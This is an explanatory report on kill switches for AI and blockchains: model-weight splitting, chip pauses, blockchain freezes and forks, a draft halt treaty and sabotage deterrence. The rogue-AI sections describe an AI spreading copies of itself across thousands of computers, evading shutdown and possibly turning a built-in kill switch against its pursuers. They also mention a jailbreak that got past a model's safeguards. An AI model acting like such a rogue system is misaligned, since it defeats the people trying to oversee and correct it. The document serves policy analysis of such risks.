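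The main drawback is that the model runs more slowly. Suppose 6,000 kilometres of cable connect each pair of countries. A signal takes about 30 milliseconds to cover that distance, so each token spends 90 milliseconds travelling round the loop. The table is for a model with 100 layers that needs 10 milliseconds of computing per token. In its last row, the weights are divided differently: each country holds a third of every layer, and the three have to exchange results 100 times per token.

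| Where the weights are | Travel time per token | Time to write 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All in one place | Almost none | 10 seconds |
| Each country holds a third of the layers | 90 milliseconds | 100 seconds |
| Each country holds a third of every layer | 3 seconds | 50 minutes |

Dividing the model by layers makes a single answer ten times slower in this example. Total output could fall much less, because each country can work on other requests while it waits. The full delay would apply to an agent working through a long series of steps. That makes the model less useful, but it also gives anyone watching it more time to intervene.

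Requiring all three countries has the same drawback as requiring three signatures, because a fault or political dispute in any one of them stops the model. The designers could instead store each part in two countries. If the first country held parts 1 and 2, the second parts 2 and 3, and the third parts 3 and 1, any two could run the whole model if the third dropped out. But no country could then stop the model alone, and any two could combine their parts and exclude the third.

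A split would also make theft harder, because a thief would have to break into at least two sites and, without the duplicates, all three. But several things could undermine it:

- Whoever trains the model in one place starts with a complete copy. The other countries would have to trust that the trainer had deleted it, since nobody can prove that no copy remains. Training the model across all three sites would avoid this but would be slower.
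- If one company ran the machines in all three countries, its staff might be able to bring the parts together. The split needs separate operators as well as separate territories.
- While the model is running, two countries working together can record what goes into the missing layers and what comes out. They could use those records to train a replacement, probably for much less than it would cost to train the whole model again.

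Cutting off a part would therefore stop the model immediately, but the other holders might later revive it if they were determined to.

### Do open weights fit with a pause?

Buterin also sympathises with companies that release open-weight models, including Chinese ones. In EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he argues that public weights could reduce the advantage of closed laboratories and give more people access to defensive tools. This appears to contradict his interest in a pause, because nobody can recall an open-weight model.

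However, the soft pause doesn't depend on recalling anything, because it acts on chips. An industrial chip without its weekly signatures won't run any model, open or closed. A pause could therefore stop an open-weight developer from training its next model as effectively as it could stop OpenAI.

A soft pause would do much less about a dangerous model that was already public. Suppose the world has a million AI chips and the model needs eight of them. A 99% cut in computing power would leave the equivalent of 10,000 chips, enough to run 1,250 copies at once. The cut might still help people fighting a rogue system, because the system would have far fewer copies. But a criminal who wanted help with one attack would need only one copy. Open weights and a soft pause are compatible if the pause starts before anyone releases the dangerous model, and mostly incompatible afterwards.

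In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz objects more broadly to such compromises, arguing that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also let anyone publish any open model, whatever the government decides. He was criticizing the opposition to a bill in Congress, not Buterin, but his argument applies to any policy that leaves open weights entirely unrestricted.

Buterin in effect answers that the alternatives are worse. In a post quoted by CryptoPotato, he called guardrails that make models "refuse to create bad stuff" a weak solution, and he fears that governments would then ban open-source systems or back one "approved" company. He would accept that nobody can recall a model if this kept one company from controlling the only copy, and he would rely on better defences to limit the harm.

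Whether that is a worthwhile tradeoff depends on how quickly defenders can use the same models. A software company might fix a flaw within days of an AI finding it, but a new vaccine takes months at best, and people then have to receive it. Open weights therefore look considerably riskier for biology than for computer security.

The transparent sandbox is harder to reconcile with open weights, because splitting a model's weights achieves nothing if anyone can download them. Buterin could support both only for different models, or under different assumptions about how dangerous AI will become.

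He has also grown more sceptical of political campaigns to restrain AI. In 2021 he donated cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that later welcomed Trump's support for a kill switch. The group sold it for about $500 million. In March 2026 he distanced himself from the group's politics, warning that big, well-funded campaigns can solve problems in a way that is "both authoritarian and fragile". By November he considered attempts to slow AI down hopeless, according to *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026).

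This doesn't necessarily mean he has abandoned the soft pause, which he always made conditional on milder measures failing. But the pause would require the kind of large-scale political agreement he now distrusts, and that agreement would have to come years in advance, while manufacturers were still replacing the old chips.

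## How can a blockchain be stopped, and who can do it?

People have stopped blockchains, or parts of them, many times, usually because of a theft, whereas nobody has tried a soft pause on AI chips. The developer of a smart contract can pause that one program. The issuer of a token can freeze it, validators can halt the whole network, and users can adopt a fork that changes the record. Stopping more of the network usually requires more people to agree.

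### Pausing a contract

A pausable contract stores a setting that its main functions check before running. The contract's developer decides in advance which account, or group of accounts, may change the setting. While the setting is "paused", the contract rejects deposits, withdrawals or trades, but the rest of the blockchain keeps running.

NEAR Intents, a service for swapping cryptocurrency between blockchains, halted on 1 October 2026 after losing about $3.8 million. According to The Block's *NEAR Intents halts services after $3.8 million exploit, promises full compensation* (2026), the cause was a bug in how the service's deposit and withdrawal system interacted with its smart contract. The team fixed the contract and expected to reopen within an hour, but it kept deposits and withdrawals on 11 networks closed for roughly another 12 hours.

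Chainflip, an exchange that also works across blockchains, disabled deposits, withdrawals and swaps only after its Ethereum vault had lost its entire liquid balance. An attacker took about $4.86 million from the vault in under ten minutes on 21 November, according to The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026). The pause may have protected the exchange's vaults on Bitcoin and Solana, which the attack apparently didn't touch.

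The attacker seems to have had a valid signature from the key that controls the vault. Chainflip's 150 validators hold that key in pieces, and 100 of them must take part in each signature. The company hasn't explained how the attacker got around this requirement. Chainflip normally numbers withdrawals consecutively and had reached about 315,000, but the attacker's withdrawal had a 39-digit number. A contract that rejected numbers out of sequence would have blocked this withdrawal before anyone noticed an attack, although a more careful attacker could have used the right number.

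Pauses work better against a second theft. In April 2026 someone stole $292 million from Kelp DAO, which issues a token called rsETH that represents deposits of Ethereum's currency, ether. Value The Markets' *KelpDAO and LayerZero Dispute Over $292 Million Exploit* reports that, according to the analytics firm Chainalysis, Kelp's quick pause helped prevent a second theft, of $95 million. But Kelp could pause only its own contracts, and the attacker used the stolen rsETH as collateral to borrow around $236 million in forms of ether from lending markets run by others.

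### Freezing tokens

A stablecoin is a token whose issuer aims to keep it worth one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Each company's contract rejects any transfer from an account on its list of blocked accounts. The issuer can freeze an account by adding it to that list, without help from validators or the account's owner.

In August 2021 an attacker took about $610 million from Poly Network, a service that moved tokens between blockchains. Tether froze the roughly $33 million that was in USDT, about 5% of the total. It could not freeze the rest, most of which the attacker later chose to return.

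About four-fifths of what Chainflip lost was in USDC and USDT, which their issuers could have frozen. The attacker moved the coins too fast for either issuer to act, then sent nearly all the proceeds through Tornado Cash, a service that mixes deposits to hide their origin. Thieves have good reason to swap stablecoins for ether quickly, because ether has no issuer and no list of blocked accounts.

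Even so, part of the ether from the Kelp theft was frozen, because the attacker had left it on Arbitrum One, a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum. If nine of the 12 members of its Security Council agree, they can change the network's code in an emergency. On the night of 20–21 April 2026, the council froze 30,766 ether, worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). That was about a quarter of the theft.

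Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council froze an attacker's ether. The council upgraded the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, adding a function that let it send a transaction from the attacker's account without the attacker's signature. It used the function to move the ether to an account that nobody can spend from, then restored the original contract. All of this happened in one step, so nobody else could use the function. Only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can release the ether.

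Arbitrum had no freeze function for this purpose, so the council wrote one, used it and then removed it. Anyone who can upgrade a contract can therefore do whatever a kill switch could do, and much more, so a user checking a contract for a kill switch also needs to know who can upgrade it.

### Halting the whole chain

On 6 October 2022 an attacker exploited a bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains) to create two million new BNB, the currency of BNB Chain, worth about $570 million. The network had only 26 active validators, and they stopped when its team asked them to. BNB Chain was halted for about eight hours and restarted with software that blocked the attacker's accounts. The attacker had already moved around $100 million to other networks, but most of the rest was stuck.

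The halt also stopped every honest user's payments. Validators on another network, Sui, used a narrower method in May 2025, after an attacker took about $223 million from an exchange called Cetus. The attacker had already moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Sui's validators froze about $162 million by ignoring transactions from the attacker's accounts, while other users could still make transactions.

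Validators on networks like Sui put up money, called their stake, and their votes count in proportion to it. A transaction on Sui needs the support of validators with two-thirds of the stake, so a group with just over a third can block anyone's account by refusing to sign. Taking the money back required new software that would move the frozen funds without the attacker's signature. Validators and other holders voted on it, with about 91% of the stake in favor.

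### Adopting a fork

The best-known fork followed a theft from The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. It held $250 million in ether at its peak, according to Cloudflare's *Kill Switches*, an undated guide for programmers. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in the fund's withdrawal code to take about $50 million.

Ethereum had no council that could freeze the money, so its developers could only publish new software and hope that people would run it. Their fork moved all of The DAO's ether into a new contract, from which investors could withdraw their share. Most of the network adopted it on 20 July. Those who objected kept running the old software, and their version, in which the theft was never reversed, became a separate network called Ethereum Classic.

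This took 33 days, far longer than any of the other stops. It worked because The DAO's own rules kept the stolen ether in a holding contract for about a month before the attacker could spend it. Chainflip's attacker emptied the vault in less than ten minutes. Once stolen money has passed through an exchange, a fork that takes it back also takes it from the people who bought it in good faith. A contract that delays large withdrawals gives slow decision-makers a chance to act, but customers who want their money at once have to wait.

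### The Parity wallets

A year later Ethereum's users faced a similar choice and refused to fork. Parity Technologies, a software company, offered wallets that required several owners to approve a payment. Each wallet held its owners' money and passed their instructions to a shared contract, the library, which contained the code for sending payments. This avoided storing the same code hundreds of times.

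Thieves robbed some of these wallets in July 2017. Parity released a new library a day later, but it contained another bug, according to Condon's *Postmortem*. The library was built like a wallet, but nobody had set its owner, and anyone could call the function that did so. It also had a self-destruct function that only its owner could use.

A user of the code-sharing site GitHub pointed out the problem in August and recommended that Parity fill in the owner itself, according to the law firm Proskauer. Parity treated this as a suggested enhancement and left it for a regular update, the security company Sophos reports.

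The update had not come by 6 November, when a user called devops199 made himself the library's owner and triggered its self-destruct function, which deleted it. "I accidentally killed it," he wrote on GitHub in *anyone can kill your contract*. The 587 wallets that relied on the library's code could no longer send money. They held 513,774 ether, then worth about $154 million.

Devops199 noticed that the wallets' ownership check now returned "true" for any account. Each wallet still forwarded the check to the library's address, which was now empty, and Ethereum treats a call to an empty address as successful. A payment order would also appear to succeed, but no money would move. The wallets' code fixed the library's address permanently, so their owners couldn't switch to a replacement.

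Patrick McCorry, a cryptocurrency researcher at University College London, told Fortune (2017) that only a fork could restore the library. In December, Parity proposed four versions of a fork, all of which would let someone put new code at the address of a contract that had destroyed itself. Hacking Distributed (2017), a blog on computer security, warned that other contracts may still rely on the old address, and that whoever revived it could replace harmless code with something else. In a vote weighted by ether in April 2018, about 55% opposed a plan to restore the library, and the money is still locked.

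No obvious principle separates this case from The DAO. Both losses came from faulty code, and nobody disputed who owned the money in Parity's wallets. But The DAO had held about 14% of all ether, compared with about 0.5% in Parity's wallets. Inaction would also have rewarded a thief in The DAO's case, whereas no thief had Parity's ether. Many users also saw how much trouble the 2016 fork had caused. An owner who counts on a fork as a last resort is relying on the agreement of other users, who have no obligation to help.

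Cloudflare advises programmers to include a kill switch in every contract and also cites Parity as an example of the danger. The switch in Parity's library worked as designed, but it had no limit on who could use it and no way to restart the library. Since March 2024, Ethereum's self-destruct function has no longer deleted a contract that already exists, so the same accident would now leave the library's code in place.

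### A network designed to keep going

Some blockchains stop if validators with a third of the stake go offline, so a government with power over enough validators would have a kill switch. Ethereum's designers tried to avoid this with a mechanism called the inactivity leak.

Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have approved it. If more than a third of the stake is offline, the other validators can still add blocks but can't make them final. After about 26 minutes, a penalty called the inactivity leak begins to shrink the stake of the offline validators, slowly at first and then faster. It continues until the validators still online hold two-thirds of the remaining stake.

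Suppose a share *p* of the stake goes offline, and the leak leaves those validators with a fraction *y* of what they had. The online validators then hold (1 − *p*) out of a total of (1 − *p*) + *py*. Their share reaches two-thirds when *y* = (1 − *p*)/(2*p*).

With 40% offline, *y* is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so the offline validators must lose a quarter of their stake. Their 40 units become 30, and the total falls from 100 to 90. At the penalty rates Ethereum set in 2022, an offline validator keeps about e^(−*t*²/2²⁵) of its stake after *t* periods of 6.4 minutes, which gives the approximate times below.

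| Stake that goes offline | Share of it that the leak must destroy | Time until blocks become final again |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7% | 7 days |
| 40% | 25% | 14 days |
| 45% | 39% | 18 days |
| 50% | 50% | 21 days |

Payments continue more slowly during those days, and a cautious exchange would probably refuse to credit a deposit that isn't final. In May 2023, a software fault took many validators offline, and the leak ran briefly on the live network before they recovered.

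The leak also makes it expensive to obey a shutdown order. If a country bans Ethereum, a validator there keeps losing stake while it is offline but still subject to the network's rules. An operator with enough warning could withdraw instead, but would have to wait in a queue.

The leak carries another risk if the network splits. Suppose a government cut its internet links to the rest of the world, leaving half the stake on each side. Each half would register the other as offline and drain the other's stake. After about three weeks, both would start making blocks final, creating two versions of Ethereum with different records of who owns what. A network that halted instead would avoid this split, but it would be easy to stop.

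### Recovering from a 51% attack

The leak only penalizes validators who are offline, so it doesn't deter those who stay online and misbehave. A group with more than half the stake can censor transactions by ignoring every block that contains them. A government might prefer this to a shutdown, since it could stop particular people from making payments without other users noticing.

The existing remedy is a fork, in which honest validators would leave the censored chain and continue on their own chain. There, the attackers would count as offline and the leak would shrink their stake. If the attackers held 51% of the stake, this would take about three weeks. The difficulty is getting thousands of people to choose the same fork during an attack.

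Buterin wants software to handle most of the response to a 51% attack, he said in a speech reported in The Block's *Vitalik Buterin pushes for Ethereum to respond to 51% attacks* (2024). Each validator's computer would watch for censorship. If it found any, it would reject the majority's chain and move to the same minority fork as other honest computers. He accepts that the whole network will never move automatically, but he wants to give people one obvious fork to rally around so they have less to argue about.

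Detecting censorship is the hard part, because a transaction missing from the record may have been censored or may have arrived late, and computers in different places see messages at different times. An attacker could split the honest computers by timing a transaction so that half of them classify it as censored and half do not. Longer waiting times reduce that risk but let real censorship last longer.

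A network can also stop because the people who maintain it leave, a risk that Buterin's "walkaway test" addresses. An application passes if its users would still have their assets after the company behind it and all its servers disappeared. In January 2026 he applied the test to Ethereum, writing that the network should reach a point where it would stay useful even if its developers never changed it again. He compared the applications he wants to a hammer, which belongs to its buyer whatever happens to the manufacturer.

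Ethereum doesn't pass the test yet. One of his conditions was resistance to quantum computers, and his December warning about validators' signatures means that somebody still has to replace those signatures. Parity's wallets show a drawback of meeting such a test. They could keep running without any company or server, and for the same reason no company could repair them.

### Does European law require a switch?

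The European Union has required an off switch in some smart contracts since 12 September 2025. Article 36 of its Data Act requires "safe termination and interruption", meaning functions that can reset or stop a contract. The vendor must also control access, keep records after a shutdown and declare that the contract complies. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *What are the implications of the EU Data Act* notes that vendors assess compliance themselves, and that the blockchain industry challenged the "kill switch" provision.

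The rule is much narrower than that dispute suggests. It covers only contracts that carry out agreements to share data, such as one that pays a farmer whenever an insurer reads data from his tractor. It would not have applied to The DAO, Parity's wallets or Chainflip.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would remove the smart-contract requirements in Article 36, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. A May 2026 draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also supported deleting the article, citing the lack of agreed technical standards, the cost of compliance and a termination rule "potentially incompatible" with public blockchains.

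That last reason is only partly right, because many contracts on public blockchains have someone who can pause them. The conflict is with contracts whose developers deliberately gave up control, because a legal duty to keep a switch amounts to a ban on those contracts.

Article 36 stands for now. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that talks on a final text could not begin until the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

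### Who should hold the switch?

A dozen people on Arbitrum's council and 26 validators on BNB Chain could act within hours or days because control was concentrated. A thief, a court or a government could also exploit that concentration by putting pressure on a small group. Alston, Killian and David argue in *Killswitch Protocols* that wider control lets more people object to a bad shutdown but also gives an outsider more ways to get hold of the switch. They regard this as a trade-off that designers have to manage, because no design removes it.

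Some organisations let holders of a token vote on how to spend a common fund. Where the tokens cost less than the fund was worth, groups of raiders have bought enough of them to win a vote and pay the money out, without breaking any rule in the code. Someone could buy control of a kill switch that works by token vote in the same way, and a competitor might pay more for it than the users would.

Automating a kill switch removes the people who could be bribed or threatened, but Alston and colleagues think it suits only systems with a measurable limit, such as the maximum current in a circuit. A contract could safely stop itself if withdrawals exceeded a set amount in an hour, but it could not distinguish a theft from a legitimate large withdrawal.

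Control can also be shared very widely if mistakes do little harm. Any worker at Toyota's factories could stop the whole assembly line, and Alston and colleagues credit this with a significant part of the company's success, because the workers nearest a fault knew most about it. They doubt it would work without a high level of trust between workers and managers. Parity in effect gave everyone on the internet the power to stop its system, with no way to restart it.

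Stock exchanges can limit the harm from a mistaken halt by suspending one company's shares instead of closing the whole market. Even a well-targeted halt may only postpone trouble, because pressure to trade can build until trading resumes. A lending service that pauses after a theft faces the same problem if its depositors are all waiting to withdraw their funds.

### AI agents with money on a blockchain

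Alston and colleagues expect the need for kill switches to grow as organisations automate more of their work. AI agents can already pay for online services in stablecoins through systems such as x402, a payment standard that the American exchange Coinbase launched in 2025. If such an agent went wrong, its owner could cut off its model and Circle could freeze its USDC. Freezing any ether it held on Ethereum itself would require a fork or the cooperation of most validators.

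Shutting down an AI agent's model is easier than freezing its money on a blockchain, because the model runs on ordinary servers. If a large model ran inside a smart contract, every validator would have to repeat its calculations, which would cost far too much.

An owner can keep an AI agent's money in a contract that limits how much the agent can spend each day. The limit works even if nobody is watching and the agent acts faster than any issuer could respond. It does not cover contracts that the agent has created itself. If an agent publishes a contract without a pause function and its owner then shuts the agent down, the contract stays on the blockchain and keeps working for anyone who uses it.

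## Could AI be switched off across a country or the world?

Like a blockchain, an AI system that had copied itself onto thousands of computers could not be stopped from any single place, and the owners of those computers might not know they were running it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three ways the United States could respond to such a system on its own and at short notice: nuclear explosions that damage electronics, an internet shutdown, and AI programs sent to attack the rogue system. The paper assumes that the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it threatens an imminent catastrophe.

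### Three last resorts

One way to try to wreck the hardware an AI runs on would be to explode a nuclear warhead high above the ground. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, which causes sudden high voltages in wires and antennas. At the pulse's peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components connected to it.

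A building with metal siding and no windows would reduce the pulse to a tenth, so the same antenna inside it would pick up only 50 volts. Vermeer expects large computing facilities to be among the better-protected buildings. One warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

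People in those areas could lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight whatever remained of the AI. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be a viable option. If officials knew which data centres to target, they could cut the power instead. Otherwise they would have to black out whole countries, without being able to test beforehand whether that would work.

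An internet shutdown would aim to prevent the AI from spreading further and its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest ones all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. Washington would need control of nearly all of them, and most are probably based abroad.
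- Twelve organisations run the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine have their headquarters in the United States and three in allied countries, so Vermeer thinks this might be the easier target. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies of the addresses expired. But an AI that already had the numerical addresses wouldn't need the names.
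- Crews could disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel through more than a thousand other exchanges, satellites and private links.

Any of these could interrupt payments, traffic control, public safety services and the control systems of essential industries. Existing copies of the AI would keep running, and people would have to find and delete them without the internet to coordinate. Vermeer thinks the first two methods may be feasible, at least for a while, but doubts that they would hold back a very capable AI.

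His third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue one. Programs he calls "digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer, using up processing power so that the rogue AI had less. The hunter/killer AI he described to Hall would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Either program would have to break into other people's computers, and the vermin would also slow down legitimate work there.

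A hunter's makers could give it whole data centres, a large advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal computing power. But tight controls might make the hunter too weak to defeat the rogue AI, and without them it could become a second rogue AI. The rogue AI might also find and use a kill switch built into the vermin. Vermeer considers these tools highly speculative, but more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown.

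He suggests layering the options, with hunter programs first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear pulses only if everything else failed. The first two partly conflict, because the hunters would need the internet to reach the copies.

### Why scale matters so much

A local cutoff needs only one owner to act at a known site. Vermeer told Hall that a global shutdown would be almost impossible. It would require finding every copy of the AI and getting a great many owners to cooperate, including some in hostile countries.

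It also has to succeed almost everywhere. Suppose a rogue AI has 1,000 copies and defenders have a 99% chance of removing each one. They will miss ten on average, and their chance of removing them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If the ten remaining copies double every day, there will be 1,000 again within a week. For a 90% chance of removing every copy, the defenders would need a 99.99% chance of removing each one.

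Vermeer therefore has more confidence in planning and prevention than in any of his three options. Governments that had agreed on a plan before the crisis could each act quickly on their own territory, where cutting power and cables works.

### Preparing to halt AI in advance

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wants governments to build the ability to stop AI development long before they need it. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "off switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for a worldwide halt on demand. The paper argues that even people who see no need for a halt now should want that ability.

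*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains a draft treaty that would begin the halt as soon as it took effect. The United States and China would lead the agreement. Its training limits are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
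|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, as further training of a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The ban is deliberately strict. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

The treaty would give countries 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and move it to a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. The treaty's technical body could pause any approved run that showed worrying abilities. If a country broke the rules, others would know where its chips were and could disable them. A global shutdown would then mean shutting down many known sites.

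### Could inspectors find the chips?

The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make advanced AI chips. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the website of the pro-halt book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, identifies two. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of a key machine for making the most advanced ones. Replacing this supply chain would probably take more than a decade. Scher (2025) estimates in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make the main component of all these chips, though he calls the figure speculative. Inspectors could count the chips as they left the factories.

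Huawei's growth in China has weakened this premise. That would matter a great deal if China stayed out of the treaty, but little if it joined and allowed inspectors into the factories.

Existing chips are harder to track, and there are more of them every year. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. If inspectors always missed 1% of the world's chips, tenfold growth would leave ten times as many hidden. Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not the percentage.

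The table shows how easily Scher and colleagues think inspectors could find a hidden cluster, and what its owner could do with it. The times assume that each H100 runs at half its maximum speed, as in the treaty's example, and that large clusters are as efficient as small ones.

| Hidden H100 chips | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
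| 16 | No need to register | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A cluster of 1,000 chips, which inspectors might never find, could complete a training run at the treaty's limit in less than two weeks, but a run a hundred times larger would take it more than three years. The treaty would therefore be much better at preventing very large training runs than at enforcing its own limit.

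Better algorithms would gradually remove that protection. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. After four more years at that rate, developers could match today's 10²⁶-operation run with 1/81 of the computation, and the same 1,000 chips would finish in about two weeks. MIRI would therefore also ban research into better algorithms. Scher admits that compliance looks hard to check and calls this one of the plan's weak points.

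### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models limit any wide shutdown. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had published the weights of many of them. The treaty restricts only heavy further training of these models, on the premise that nobody can stop people from using them. People could evade even that restriction with small clusters, since 16 H100s would reach the limit of 10²³ operations in about ten weeks.

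The owner of those 16 chips could also run two copies of a model that needs eight chips without registering anything. Neither an internet shutdown nor a licensing scheme for new chips would stop those copies.

Barnett and colleagues list two possible technical remedies: designing models to run only on particular hardware, and making them impossible to retrain for dangerous purposes. They rate both at their lowest level of readiness, meaning that not even a working prototype exists. Limiting new open releases requires no new technology, but it does not affect models that are already public.

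The treaty therefore has to begin before anyone publishes a model that is dangerous to run. In August 2025 Scher said that, to his knowledge, nobody had yet trained a dangerous model. The Hugging Face breach makes that claim harder to defend, although OpenAI had not published the model behind it. If a model with the same skills had public weights, limits on training would come too late. Barnett and colleagues warn that regulating dangerous AI at that stage would be much more invasive and might be impossible.

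### Countries that stay out

A halt also fails if one capable country keeps going. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues expect nearly everyone else to join because the two countries have so much influence.

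Members would first withhold AI chips and chipmaking equipment from those who refused. They could then impose sanctions and finally act directly to disrupt the project. MIRI uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. That treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. In its draft, MIRI treats even one superintelligence built by an outsider as comparable in danger to a mass nuclear exchange, so its treaty would have to prevent proliferation more reliably than the nuclear treaty has.

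### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to deter dangerous AI projects, an approach they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Each great power would make it known that it was ready to disable any rival project that threatened to upset the balance of power, so it would in effect hold a kill switch for its rivals' AI. It might start with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks and, if those failed, physical attacks.

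The main objection is that a government would struggle to know when to use it. Hendrycks suggests acting when thousands of AIs are carrying out fully automated AI research, which he expects to take months and to be visible from outside. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by a single researcher, replies that the change might be too fast to catch, or too gradual to give a clear signal because each new model automates a little more of the work. Even developers often can't predict what their next model will be able to do.

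AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's progress in AI. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials in January 2025.

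False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose that one in 50 large AI projects is dangerous, and that spies flag 90% of the dangerous ones but also 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 dangerous ones and 98 harmless ones. If a country acted on every alarm, about five out of six projects it attacked would be harmless.

Sabotage may also merely delay a project. A developer whose training run is corrupted can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that the MIRI essay describes, the United States and China slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them.

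Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that great powers would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make the threats stable. This is a reasonable prediction about how frightened governments behave, but it doesn't solve the problem of knowing when to act. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the main players already believe in it, and that better hardware and algorithms would probably make deterrence temporary.

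The MIRI essay suggests setting the trigger earlier, when a country starts building advanced chip factories or large data centres, which outsiders can see. A treaty register would help because any large unregistered cluster would be a clear violation. Deterrence and a treaty could therefore support each other, although governments would have to give up some useful AI to avoid setting off such an early trigger.

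### What have governments agreed to?

The diplomacy of late 2026 falls far short of either plan. Axios reported that, after a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a further agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither side put it in a written statement.

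Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. An incident channel could help two governments coordinate local shutdowns in a crisis, but none of these agreements requires anyone to register a chip, stop a training run or rehearse a shutdown.

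## Who may order a shutdown, and under what rules?

No treaty lets one government switch off another's AI, but a government can order a company under its jurisdiction to switch off an AI system. The largest real case is the US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026. It barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company responded by withdrawing both models for everyone.

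Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released both models on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of the company's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got round its safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning,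 according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to get the company to pull the model. A source on Anthropic's side said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

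At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. From then on, it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, even those who were in the United States or on its own staff. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline.

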